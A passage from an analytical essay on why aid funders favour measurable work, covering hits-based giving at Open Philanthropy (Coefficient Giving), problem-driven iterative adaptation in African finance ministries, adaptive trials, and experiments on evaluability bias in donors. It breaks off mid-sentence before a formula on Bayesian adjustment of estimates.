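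Reporting may also protect an aid budget from cuts. Valters and Whitty counted no more than 11 articles a year about DFID's spending in the *Daily Mail*, a newspaper hostile to aid, before 2010, and 36 in 2012. Suppose that collecting numbers makes each pound achieve 10 percent less but prevents a 20 percent cut. Reporting would then be the right choice even though it made every project worse, because a £100 million budget would do as much good as £90 million spent without the reporting burden, while an agency that refused to report would have only £80 million.

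It's unclear how often reporting gives this much protection. Britain's main parties had promised to raise aid before Mitchell introduced his reforms. USAID ranked first for its performance reports, but people still complained that it couldn't show results, and it was closed in 2025. The American HIV programme, which had good data on outcomes, fared better than most that year.

Natsios recommends giving politicians simple output figures to defend aid while managers use other evidence to run it. This is sensible, but it would be hard to keep the output figures out of management decisions. DFID needed figures for the public, and once it began to allocate money by them, its country offices had a strong incentive to promise more of whatever it counted.

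## Giving that accepts weak evidence for a chance of large gains

A government aid agency has to satisfy auditors and voters, but a private foundation mostly doesn't, so it can fund work that will probably fail or whose results nobody can measure for decades. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that foundations should use this freedom for hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few succeed on a very large scale. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz as its main donors, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

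### Karnofsky's reasons for backing likely failures

Karnofsky judges grants by their expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. By this standard, a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good as preventing 500 for certain.

This arithmetic doesn't favour risky grants, but Karnofsky has other reasons to think the best grants will often be risky. Governments have to justify their spending to the public, and companies need profits, so early or unpopular ideas may depend on philanthropists. He also compares this kind of giving to venture capital, as Kremer does.

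Karnofsky chose his historical examples for the size of their effects, whether or not everyone would welcome them. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farm research that led to the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick reportedly paid for all the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on changing the legal profession, with no way of predicting whether they would succeed.

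He also chose them because they succeeded. He replies that these donors would have been on fairly short lists of the leading philanthropists in their fields, so he didn't pick them from a huge number of candidates. That only partly answers the objection, because even a few donors may have made thousands of grants.

An early estimate by Open Philanthropy avoids some of this problem by counting the whole cost of one foundation's campaign against smoking, about $700 million. If the campaign reduced the number of smokers by 10 million, it cost about $70 per smoker, which compares well with the $80 per year of life that Open Philanthropy then estimated for its top charity. But Open Philanthropy hadn't checked the foundation's figures, and the foundation's own evaluation gave a range of 5.3 million to 14.2 million for the reduction.

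Karnofsky rejects any rule that would have excluded the biggest successes. He doesn't require strong evidence, a good chance of success or agreement among experts, although he would worry if no experienced person agreed with him. He also fears that staff will avoid a grant because its public write-up would be hard to make convincing. Open Philanthropy therefore had other staff write the public explanation after the main decision. This addresses a cause of measurability bias, since measured results are usually easier to defend in writing.

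Karnofsky's attitude to conflicts of interest is more worrying. People who know a small field well are often friends, and he lived with people who shared his interest in effective giving. He wants staff to disclose such ties and look for opposing views, but he would still make some grants that have strong support from friends and little from anyone else.

He recommends looking for problems that are important, neglected by other funders and possible to make progress on, instead of following the usual rules. A funder should consider the best and worst plausible results, then give most of the decision-making power to the person who knows the subject best. It should fund strong leaders and attach few conditions.

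### How little twenty failures reveal

Well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000, according to Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. At that price, a safe charity would prevent 200 deaths with $1 million. Suppose a hits-based funder makes $1 million grants, and 5 percent of them prevent 10,000 deaths each while the rest achieve nothing. It would prevent an average of 500 deaths per grant, two and a half times as many as the safe charity.

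This funder can expect one success in 20 grants, but the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. A funder whose grants succeed only 1 percent of the time could easily have the same record of 20 failures.

| | Good funder | Poor funder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each grant succeeds | 5% | 1% |
| Average deaths prevented per $1 million | 500 | 100 |
| Chance that 20 grants all fail | 36% | 82% |
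| Chance that 100 grants all fail | 0.6% | 37% |

A donor who at first thinks a funder is equally likely to be good or poor should still see about a 30 percent chance that it is good after 20 straight failures. A hundred straight failures would be much stronger evidence that the funder is poor.

Large funders make hundreds of grants, so their results can eventually reflect the quality of their choices despite bad luck. The harder problem is often telling which grants succeeded. Economists who studied USAID's innovation fund, where a few grants also produced most of the measured return, could multiply the number of users by an estimated benefit. But if a law passes after a foundation has paid campaigners, someone has to judge whether it would have passed anyway.

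### The funder's reviews of its own grants

Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2018 when it reviewed its cage-free egg campaigns. It had given $3 million to four groups, and companies' pledges were expected to affect about 225 million hens. But some companies had made pledges before the funding began, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable. Even so, this was one of its clearer results. In 2019, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reported only "hints of impact" in its most mature causes and listed impact evaluation as a priority.

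The same year, Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* compared its grants with GiveWell's charities, and the results were discouraging. It measured grants against the value of giving a dollar to an average American. Giving that dollar to someone in extreme poverty, with about a hundredth of the income, counted as about 100 times as valuable. GiveWell's best charities appeared to be five to 15 times better than giving cash to people that poor, so a grant had to score roughly 1,000 to match them. Staff had made rough estimates for 33 large grants in American policy and scientific research before approving them. All 33 reached 100, but only eight reached 1,000.

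Open Philanthropy thought even these estimates were probably too high. The staff who made them already wanted to approve the grants, and often didn't allow for risks such as research failing to replicate.

A hits-based funder should care about the average, though, which was slightly above 1,000 when weighted by grant size. But Target Malaria, which works on genetically altering mosquitoes, received more than half the money in the eight best grants. Coefficient Giving reports in *Hits-Based Giving*, an update of Karnofsky's essay, that its funding for this kind of technology has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives. The 2019 comparison also used predictions, so it couldn't show what any grant had achieved.

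The funder does check some of its predictions. Staff often record the chance that, for example, a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed 2,850 predictions and found that staff were overconfident when they were about 90 percent sure. This feedback is useful, but a grantee can reach every milestone without helping anyone.

The updated essay lists the cage-free campaigns among the funder's hits, along with early support for the movement to allow more housing and for David Baker's protein research, which helped earn Baker a Nobel prize in 2024. The funder also admits that its grantees never got most of the pandemic preparedness funding they sought. The essay doesn't repeat the earlier doubt about whether the cage-free pledges were inevitable, and the funder doesn't explain why. The campaigns have won many more pledges since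 2018, which may justify more confidence.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and admits he has struggled for years to describe its track record crisply. The successes he lists include more than 100,000 lives saved by evidence-backed health grants and better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals. He doesn't compare these gains with the total cost of its grants, including those that failed, so readers can't calculate a return.

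In 2026 the funder also raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Coefficient Giving calls this a one-off surge and expects philanthropic funding for such work to grow. The decision shows that a funder willing to back unproven ideas still finds well-measured charities competitive, but it doesn't show that hits-based giving failed.

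### When change comes all at once

Some philosophers think comparisons with such charities are unfair to political and social campaigns. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise the practice of dividing a programme's past benefits by its cost and assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good. That assumption works for bed nets, because each extra net protects roughly as many people as the last, but it can fail badly for a campaign that achieves little until it reaches a tipping point.

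The main example is female genital mutilation. In some communities men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, so a family that gives up the practice alone may ruin its daughter's chances of marriage. If enough families stop, this disadvantage disappears and the rest have a reason to stop too. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended in much the same way within a generation.

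Suppose 1,000 families follow such a practice, it costs $1,000 to persuade each one to stop, and all the others will follow once 300 have stopped. After a charity has spent $299,000 to persuade 299 families, the other 701 still follow the practice. An evaluator who relied on past results would advise donors to stop giving, even though another $1,000 would end the practice.

The usual reply is that expected value already covers this case. Suppose a donor doesn't know where the tipping point is, but thinks it equally likely to be any number from 1 to 500. Paying $1,000 to persuade one family then has a 1-in-500 chance of freeing all 1,000 families, which averages out to two families freed. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* makes the general point that benefits that come all at once can have a smooth expected return if nobody knows when they will come.

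That answers the objection in principle, but the donor still needs a reason to believe the 1-in-500 figure. Past results won't provide one, and there may be few similar cases to learn from. Côté and Steuwer note that only China practised footbinding. They also argue that if a test can measure the benefits of nets but not those of a successful campaign, a better score for nets doesn't show that nets are better.

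Broi finds a more practical problem with looking for the best use of the next dollar. Suppose two donors can each pay for half of a campaign. If both fund it, together they do 2 units of good. If both fund direct aid instead, they do 1 unit, and if one funds the campaign while the other funds aid, they do 0.6. A donor who expects the other to fund aid should do the same, even though both would prefer the campaign to go ahead. They could solve this by talking, but only if someone had considered a project too large for either to fund alone. Broi finds it hard to name uncontroversial projects of this kind, so the example shows only how donors could miss one.

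Berger's experience gives the argument some support. He describes Coefficient Giving's past approach as "marginalist", but says that many of its best grants became possible only after it recruited a founder or helped create an organisation. A funder calculating where to give the next dollar could easily miss these opportunities, because at first there was nothing to fund.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors may reasonably choose either campaigns or bed nets, not that campaigns are better. A cautious donor can prefer the surer benefit, but if every donor does this every time, they will always choose health and income over liberty and justice.

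### Gabriel's charge of bias

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Iason Gabriel argues that the effective altruism movement has several methodological biases. One is that its preference for randomized trials favours fields that already have many of them. When he wrote, all but one of the charities recommended by GiveWell and a similar group, Giving What We Can, treated neglected tropical diseases. He thinks this may have led donors to overlook campaigning.

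He also argues that evaluators leave out benefits they can't easily count. Suppose a country can spend its whole HIV budget on condoms, or spend 10 percent of it on drugs for people who already have the virus. Condoms alone may save more lives, but funding some drugs gives everyone the hope of treatment if they fall ill. Similarly, contractors may build a better village water system than the villagers would, but villagers who build their own may maintain it longer and learn skills they can reuse.

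Expected value can include hope, skills and a longer-lasting water system, as defenders can reply, but Gabriel's complaint is mainly about what evaluators actually count. He acknowledges that the movement had begun to respond. GiveWell had reduced its reliance on cost-effectiveness estimates, and Open Philanthropy had judged campaigns for prison reform using natural experiments, which are comparisons that arise without a researcher assigning anyone to a group. He still wanted clear public standards for assessing advocacy groups, and help for charities that couldn't afford to produce evidence.

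Hits-based giving answers much of the complaint about trials, but it doesn't fully meet another of Gabriel's objections, that a donor who keeps moving to whatever now has the highest expected value may leave a cause too early. Campaigners against slavery kept going when their chances looked poor, which helped them gain expertise and notice political openings. The funder has supported work on housing reform and farm animals for about a decade, so hits-based giving doesn't always lead donors to leave early.

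### Who checks the funder's judgement?

Hits-based giving reduces measurability bias because it lets a funder support promising work that could never pass a trial. But it largely replaces measured evidence with trust in a small group of people. Karnofsky said he expected that Open Philanthropy's explanations would often fail to convince people who didn't already trust it, and he thought its work would mainly suit donors with time to investigate for themselves.

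Outsiders can check GiveWell's work more easily. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* compares past grants with what GiveWell expected them to achieve. GiveWell found and corrected an error in one of its estimates less than two weeks after publishing the report. A similar mistake about whether a grant changed a housing law might never be found.

Coefficient Giving has brought back some safeguards. It now funds only projects with clear goals and "legible outputs". It also treats high uncertainty as a practical reason to favour safer grants, because it suspects its estimates are more often too high than too low. These precautions are sensible, but they bring back some of the pressure to choose work with visible results.

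A better check would be for outside researchers to choose past grants at random and estimate what each achieved. The estimates would be rough. A small sample could also miss the few grants that mattered most, so the researchers should examine all the largest claimed successes too. Donors would then have better evidence than a list of successes chosen by the funder.

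## Learning by local trial and error instead of fixed targets

Hits-based giving lets a funder support work whose results nobody can measure yet, but it doesn't help the people doing the work find out whether they are making progress. An approach to reform called problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA) tries to do this. Officials start with a problem they choose themselves, make a small change, see what happens and adjust. Lant Pritchett developed PDIA with Matt Andrews of Harvard and Michael Woolcock of the World Bank. He also sees it as a way a country might build the capable state that he thinks donors neglect.

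### Institutions that only look right

Pritchett and Woolcock (2002), in *Solutions when the Solution is the Problem*, criticised a strategy they called "skipping straight to Weber", after the sociologist who described modern bureaucracy. Poor countries copied the centralised, rule-bound civil services of rich ones and expected similar results. This sometimes worked, but it often failed for services that depend on thousands of daily decisions by staff. For example, a small committee can plan a month of school lunches in one meeting, but cooks still have to turn up every day to make them.

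Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012) argue in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* that donors can make the problem worse by rewarding governments for adopting laws and procedures that experts consider best practice. Donors do this partly because a new law is a result they can show quickly. The government passes the law, the money keeps coming, and officials carry on as before. Andrews and his co-authors call this "isomorphic mimicry", which means copying how a working institution looks but not what it does. One of them reviewed the sixth in a series of education projects in an African country. Over 20 years, the previous five had tried to build both schools and a capable ministry, but had managed only the schools.

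This is a less obvious form of measurability bias than a preference for bed nets. The donor pays for better government but rewards the part it can easily check. Moving money from health to governance wouldn't solve this, because the donor might get more unused laws.

### The four principles

PDIA has four principles:

1. Work on a problem that local people have identified, instead of importing a solution.
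2. Get senior officials to let staff experiment and depart from normal practice.
3. Learn from each step quickly and use the lesson in the next one.
4. Involve many people, including the front-line staff who will have to carry out the change.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an imaginary government that gets a poor grade from donors because it has no law requiring competitive bidding. Officials keep asking why this matters until they arrive at a more concrete problem: textbooks cost 30 percent more than in neighbouring countries and have arrived a month late two years running. Possible causes include the education ministry taking too long to say what it needs and the country having only one supplier.

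Staff might start by spending a month recording deliveries in a few districts. They would compare notes every day on which sources were reliable and adjust their methods. The government might then decide to keep its only supplier but sign contracts earlier and ask communities to inspect deliveries. It would still score poorly on competitive bidding, but pupils might get their books on time.

Andrews and colleagues don't recommend PDIA for everything. They think ordinary projects do well at building schools or expanding vaccination, where people already know what to do and the main challenge is logistics.

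### Unspent money in the Central African Republic

In 2018 the Collaborative Africa Budget Reform Initiative (CABRI), an intergovernmental organisation for finance and budget ministries, ran an eight-month PDIA programme with Harvard's help. Lawson and Harris (2023), in *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea*, followed teams of six officials from each of six countries.

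In the Central African Republic, ministries weren't spending the money the government had set aside for investment, and the country's team chose to work on this problem, odd as it sounds for such a poor country. In 2017 the health ministry spent 1 percent of its investment budget and the education ministry spent 17 percent. The officials took an online course, worked to define the problem at a workshop in Pretoria in May, and then tried changes at home with a coach's support. The director of the budget and the inspector general of finance backed them and won over other senior people.

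The team's solutions were mundane. It set up a procedure for communication between the procurement directorate and the ministries, issued guidelines on feasibility studies, trained staff to use them, and got a separate budget line to pay for the studies. By 2019 the share of the investment budget that was spent had risen to 56 percent in health and 40 percent in education.

These are large changes in the problem the team had chosen, but we can't tell how much of the improvement the team caused. Spending could hardly have fallen below 1 percent, and there was no comparison group. A government can also raise this percentage by budgeting less. A ministry that spends $1 million has spent 1 percent of a $100 million budget, but 50 percent of a $2 million budget. Even a real increase in spending doesn't show that patients got better care.

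The other teams had mixed results.

| Country | Problem the team chose | Situation in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | The finance ministry didn't know when other ministries would need cash | Monthly account checks introduced and many bank accounts closed |
| Liberia | Public investment got too little money | A task force on the wage bill and a promise of more investment |
| Ghana | Ministries overspent their budgets | Some training, but no visible progress on overspending |
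| Côte d'Ivoire | Spending didn't achieve the intended results | Some training and project reviews, but no visible progress on the problem |
| Nigeria | Health got too little money | Budget cuts after a recession left no room for an increase |

The Ghanaian team found that senior people in government had approved much of the overspending, and that publicly naming the ministries responsible would be politically unacceptable. This supports a criticism Lawson and Harris take from a commentator on an IMF blog, who suggested that PDIA may be a technical response to political problems.

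Lawson and Harris conclude that PDIA works best with an influential senior backer and a dedicated team. Their evidence for the backer is weak. They consider that Lesotho's backer was not engaged enough and that Liberia's lacked influence, yet both teams made progress. The evidence for a dedicated team is stronger, because the three unsuccessful teams all struggled to hold regular meetings. But officials may also stop attending once they realise that their problem is hopeless.

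### How to monitor a plan that keeps changing

An official can check an ordinary project against the targets in its plan. A PDIA team can't say in January what it will be doing in December, but it can report how late the textbooks are, what it has tried and what it will try next. Funders can therefore keep using numbers under PDIA, but they have to stop fixing the activities in advance.

A funder still needs some way to tell learning from aimlessness, since a team that changes its plan every month might be doing either. Pritchett, Samji and Hammer (2012), in *It's All About MeE*, propose that a project run several versions of its design at once and set dates in advance for comparing them. They give the example of a manager planning to train teachers, who has to make three choices:

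- hold the training centrally or in schools
- teach subject knowledge or teaching methods
- follow up once or twice a year

These choices give eight possible designs. The manager might start with three, then drop the worst, expand the best and try a new one. Testing this way is much cheaper than a standard impact evaluation because the designs serve as comparison groups for each other, and the project already collects data on its own work. If one design does well, the manager can pay for a full evaluation.

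Pritchett and colleagues think small details of design often decide whether a programme works. In one trial in Rajasthan, nurses lost pay if they missed too many days at their clinics. After 16 months, fewer than a third were present when monitors checked, no better than in the comparison group, and the number of approved exemptions had soared. Another trial, involving the same charity and one of the same researchers, had greatly increased teachers' attendance by monitoring them with cameras. So the failure of the nurses' scheme doesn't show that incentives don't work.

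This argument also creates a problem for their proposal. Suppose a manager randomly divides 80 schools among the eight designs, with ten schools each. If the three choices don't affect one another, the manager can compare all 40 schools with central training to the 40 with training in schools. But if the choices do interact, as Pritchett and colleagues expect, the manager has to compare individual designs, ten schools against ten. This doubles the margin of error, and the manager would need 320 schools to bring it back down. Even if all eight designs were equally good, one would score highest by chance.

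In a simulation, Nadel and Pritchett (2016, *Searching for the Devil in the Details*) found that a simple step-by-step search did better than learning from randomized trials, even with only a modest number of design choices. This supports the logic of local trial and error, but it can't show that real officials would interpret their data correctly or be free to act on it.

The data a project routinely collects are also mostly about outputs. They might show which kind of training more teachers complete, but not whether their pupils learn more. Pritchett and colleagues accept this and recommend their method as an addition to impact evaluation, not a replacement for it.

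Flexible monitoring lets staff start measuring something nobody had thought of. In Nepal, many villagers used money from an anti-poverty fund to buy goats, which then began to fall ill and die. Counting only the goats bought would have made the project look successful, but the fund's administrators collected data on the illnesses and deaths and used it to press the agriculture ministry for more veterinary help.

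### What donors did with the idea

Donors usually call this way of working adaptive management. DFID's 37 Smart Rules, introduced in 2014, were meant to give staff more room for judgement. In 2016 USAID made "collaborating, learning and adapting" part of its main operational policy. R4D, a non-profit, describes a small example from Senegal, where it tested the design of a new programme and shared early findings with USAID's local office immediately so that staff could fix urgent problems. Indonesia's education ministry and Australia went further and adopted PDIA by name in a schools programme that began in 2016, as Devpolicy Blog's *The problem with 'best practice'* (2019) reports.

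But DFID's staff still had to produce numbers for its main results framework, even if they had more freedom to change a project. The governments have since closed both agencies for other reasons, so the closures are little evidence of whether adaptive management worked. CABRI still operates, and its *Annual Report 2023-2024* describes the PDIA programme, which it had just resumed, as its flagship.

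### Can PDIA show that it works?

Most of the evidence for PDIA comes from case studies, many of them written by people who took part in the work. *Learning to Target for Economic Diversification* (Andrews, Ariyasinghe and colleagues, 2017), about Sri Lanka's attempt to attract new industries, has more than 20 authors, including Sri Lankan officials who did the work with Harvard's facilitators. Participants know things that an outsider would miss, but they also have an obvious interest in making the work look successful. Harvard's Building State Capability programme published a case study of PDIA in four Indonesian districts (2020) with a notice that it isn't meant as a source of primary data.

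Lawson and Harris are more independent, and they report failures as well as successes. But the three countries they visited were the three that made progress. They chose these countries partly for convenience and admit that this may have biased their findings. They also report that most participants felt their skills had improved, and that 91 percent noted significant gains in working together. But only 24 of the 36 officials answered the final survey, and nine of the 12 who didn't were from Ghana and Nigeria, where the teams had made no progress.

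Rao (2014), in *Problem-driven iterative approaches and wider governance reform*, reports analysis suggesting that successful reforms have mostly followed PDIA's principles, sometimes without using the name. This is encouraging, but we also need to know how many failed reforms followed them. Suppose 24 of 30 successful reforms used trial and error, and so did 80 of 100 failed ones. The success rate would then be about 23 percent both with and without trial and error. Honig's comparison of aid agencies avoids this problem by including projects that did badly, but it tests whether autonomy helps field staff, not whether PDIA works.

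Lawson and Harris say it would be nearly impossible to assign countries to PDIA at random. That is a good reason not to run a trial with finance ministries, but it doesn't apply to district education offices or clinics. A donor could invite 60 district offices to each choose a problem and a way of measuring it, then pick 30 at random to get a PDIA coach. After two years, outsiders could check how many offices in each group had halved their problem. The offices could choose different problems and change their plans as often as they liked, because the trial would test the method rather than any particular solution. So PDIA is easier to measure than its supporters sometimes suggest, at least at the local level. Until someone runs trials like this, funders have reason to try PDIA where standard reforms keep failing, but not to assume that it works better.

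### Trials that move faster

Supporters of trials have meanwhile moved closer to this way of working. J-PAL's *Test, learn, adapt* (2026) argues that trials are often slow and expensive because of the questions researchers ask and the data they collect, not because of randomization. Researchers testing a job training programme can find out that trainees aren't learning anything without waiting years for earnings data. They can also randomly assign people to slightly different versions of a programme, then drop the weak versions and test new ones. Where government records or satellite images already contain the right data, they may not need an expensive survey.

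This is very similar to what Pritchett and his co-authors proposed in 2012, except that J-PAL insists on random assignment at each stage. Dean Karlan, another supporter of trials, had already promoted the idea as "nimble evaluation", according to Apolitical's *Policy evaluations fail too often. Here's how to make them more nimble*. There is also some quantitative evidence that repeated adjustment helps. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that seven of 12 successive tests of a tutoring programme produced efficiency gains.

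Fast tests can mislead if they rely on early results. In the same *Test, learn, adapt* series, Ornas, Okull and Mahoney describe a test by their organisation, Educate!, which trains young people in East Africa to start businesses. In Kenya, Educate! gave some participants start-up money so they could open a business sooner. Three to six months later, those who hadn't received money had caught up, so the extra cost wasn't worthwhile. An evaluator who counted new businesses in the first few weeks might have recommended the grants. J-PAL acknowledges this risk and says early outcomes should usually complement long-term ones.

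In August 2026 the charity CARE and the Center for Effective Global Action, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, described a new partnership built on similar ideas. Janoch, Santos and Russell (2026), in *A new rule for global development*, say that if a programme isn't delivering more impact per dollar where it operates, the organisations running it should redesign it instead of defending it. Local governments and communities are meant to help judge this, alongside researchers with cost data. The partners have no results yet because they are still considering projects, such as savings groups in Tanzania and nutrition in Nepal. They complain that donors will pay to test a new idea or run a national programme, but rarely to adapt an idea to a new place.

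Ogden had already compared the trial movement's development to PDIA, and the two camps now agree on a good deal, but they still differ over who chooses the problem. In a fast trial, an organisation usually already has a programme and wants to deliver it better. Officials using PDIA look for what is going wrong in their own ministry, and they may find that their superiors are the cause. The Ghanaian team found this, so testing different versions of a training course wouldn't have helped them.

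## Why funders and evaluators favour what they can measure

Even organisations that try to rely less on measurement, as DFID and Coefficient Giving did, tend to keep some of it or bring it back. Economists, historians and psychologists have each suggested reasons for this, some much better supported than others. Favouring measured work may also often be just good judgement.

### A bonus for one task out of two

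*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work. In its model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on the measured task. The worker is willing to put in some effort without a bonus, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort.

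Suppose an aid officer is happy to work 40 hours a week for a salary. The officer can hand out bed nets, which headquarters can count, or help the health ministry plan where nets should go, which it can't count. Neither is useful without the other, so the week's value is the hours spent on nets multiplied by the hours spent on planning. Headquarters then offers a bonus of $5 for each hour spent on nets.

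| | Salary only | Salary and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours planning with the ministry | 20 | 0 |
| Hours handing out nets | 20 | 45 |
| Value of the week's work | 400 | 0 |

Moving an hour from planning to nets earns the officer $5 and takes no extra effort, so all 40 hours go to nets. The officer also works overtime until another hour would be too tiring to be worth $5, which I assume happens at 45 hours. A bonus of one cent would also shift all planning time to nets, but it would add almost no overtime. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, as it is here, the best bonus is zero.

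The result is this extreme because the officer doesn't care which task gets done. An officer who valued the planning might keep doing some of it. Work on one task may also help with the other, for instance if delivering nets introduces the officer to the district staff who have to do the planning. In a more general version of the model, a bonus on the measured task is more worthwhile when this happens. Another solution is to split the job, with one person delivering nets for a bonus and another advising the ministry for a fixed salary.

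Much of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. People who ran McDonald's or Burger King restaurants as franchises kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. This fits their model, since a salaried manager with a sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. But this is evidence about how employers set pay, not about how much effort aid workers shift toward measured tasks. Honig's account of USAID's contractors in South Africa, who ran training sessions they could count, is more relevant, but it is one case.

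### Numbers as a defence against distrust

The model doesn't explain why an agency would commit itself to numbers. The historian Theodore Porter thinks officials usually do so because outsiders don't trust them. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he argues that strict rules of calculation are a sign of weakness, because a profession with real authority can rely on its own judgement.

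His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built canals and flood defences. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and asked few hard questions. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before the project could be authorised. Electricity companies and railways, which didn't want the government competing with them, sent people to hearings to challenge the Corps's freight traffic estimates and the interest rates it used. These challenges rarely succeeded, but they forced the Corps to spell out its methods.

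The Corps' fight with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, did more damage. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. To prevent another one, the government moved towards uniform methods under the Bureau of the Budget, which later became the Office of Management and Budget, one of the overseers Natsios complains about.

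Porter's account fits much of what happened in aid. USAID had powerful enemies in Congress and measured more than most agencies, while a foundation spending a few donors' money was free to pursue hits-based giving. GiveWell doesn't answer to Congress, but it asks strangers to trust its advice. But such examples are easy to find once one knows the theory, and historical cases can't show how much money distrust has redirected. Trust also isn't always deserved. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, blames Britain's mad cow epidemic largely on a complacent government that failed to create a database of affected herds.

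### Experiments on donors

There is better evidence that people give extra weight to whatever is easy to judge. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) asked 94 Americans how much they would give to two imaginary charities. For every $1,000, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while Charity B spent $50 and saved two. Some people saw only one charity, and others saw both.

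| | Average gift to A (five lives) | Average gift to B (two lives) |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw one charity | $156 | $254 |
| People who saw both | $310 | $102 |

People who saw one charity couldn't tell whether five lives was a lot for $1,000, but spending 60 percent on administration sounded bad. In a second study, people who saw a single charity with low administrative costs gave about as much when it saved two lives as when it saved five. A third study, about carbon emissions, found a similar shift between people who saw one charity and people who saw both, though the second group did not clearly prefer the more effective charity. In a fourth study, people gave an average of $287 when they read that a charity saved "2 lives", but $224 when they read that it saved two out of every ten people at risk.

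The money was hypothetical and the samples were small. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first study with 250 people in Britain and again found that preferences reversed. But among people who saw only one charity, the preference for low overhead was weak, and for charities helping humans it was significant only on a one-sided test. The pattern was weaker still for animal charities.

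These results only partly support the critics of aid. Both qualities were given as numbers, and people neglected the one that mattered because they had nothing to compare it with. A ranking like GiveWell's provides that comparison, so it should reduce this particular bias.

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the critics' complaint. One of the researchers was Sendhil Mullainathan, a founder of the Poverty Action Lab. In 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people, they kept the facts the same and changed only which of them appeared as numbers. In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance in the firm and the other was more likely to stay. People who saw a likelihood described in words were also told what the words meant, for example that "almost certain" was 95 percent.

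| What people saw as a number | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both qualities | 28% |
| Neither quality | 33% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44% |
| Only the chance of staying | 22% |

Since everyone had the same information, better evidence can't explain the difference. The effect also appeared when 701 people chose which of two real environmental charities would receive a dollar. It was weaker when the numbers were awkward to compare, such as 23/92 instead of 25/100, which suggests people lean on numbers because numbers are usually easy to compare. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, so professional evaluators may be too, though nobody tested them here.

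A story about one child can be more moving than a statistic. But *Quantitative biases (the ‘distorted altruist’)*, a review of research on giving, reports a meta-analysis of 41 studies in which identified victims had a very small advantage, with a correlation of 0.05.

### What journals, donors and evaluators reward

Porter thinks social scientists rely on tests of statistical significance for much the same reason that the Corps adopted cost-benefit rules. One edition of the American Psychological Association's publication manual told researchers to treat a test result "like an income tax return". An economist can produce a result that passes such a test by sending reminders to 4,000 parents, but may not be able to when studying why a single country's reform succeeded, however important the answer is.

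That gives young economists a reason to choose the reminders, but it's weak evidence that many of them do. McKenzie's count of development papers shows that journals publish plenty of work that isn't based on trials. A proper test of Pritchett's worry about talent would compare the jobs and promotions of equally able economists who chose different subjects, and I know of no such comparison.

Charities face a cruder incentive to keep their overheads low. Caviola and colleagues cite a survey in which over a third of Americans thought that a typical charity spent more than half its donations on administration and that charities should spend much less. CARE advertised that more than 90 percent of its spending supported its projects, and some charity evaluators praised low overheads. Yet studies have found no correlation between a charity's overheads and its cost-effectiveness. A charity that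 counts its evaluation staff as overhead can even lower its overheads by cutting the staff who measure its results.

GiveWell's preference for strong evidence was partly meant to change what charities are rewarded for. Karnofsky's essay *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) describes what would happen if donors gave to whichever charity had the highest estimated impact, however weak the evidence. Charities would announce that they worked on the most promising programmes and hide any signs that they ran them badly. Rewarding strong evidence discourages this, but it also discourages honest charities from doing work whose effects they can't prove.

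Giving What We Can's *Do effective altruists only value short-term, measurable outcomes?* (2021) accepts that people who look for evidence often end up supporting measurable work, because evidence about indirect or distant effects is hard to find. It says that effective altruists value other outcomes too.

### When the preference is good sense

Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. In his essay, Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to charities. He argues that a funder should start with a prior, meaning what it would expect of a programme before seeing any estimate, and adjust it towards the estimate only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies.

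If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, the adjusted figure is an average of the two, weighted by precision:

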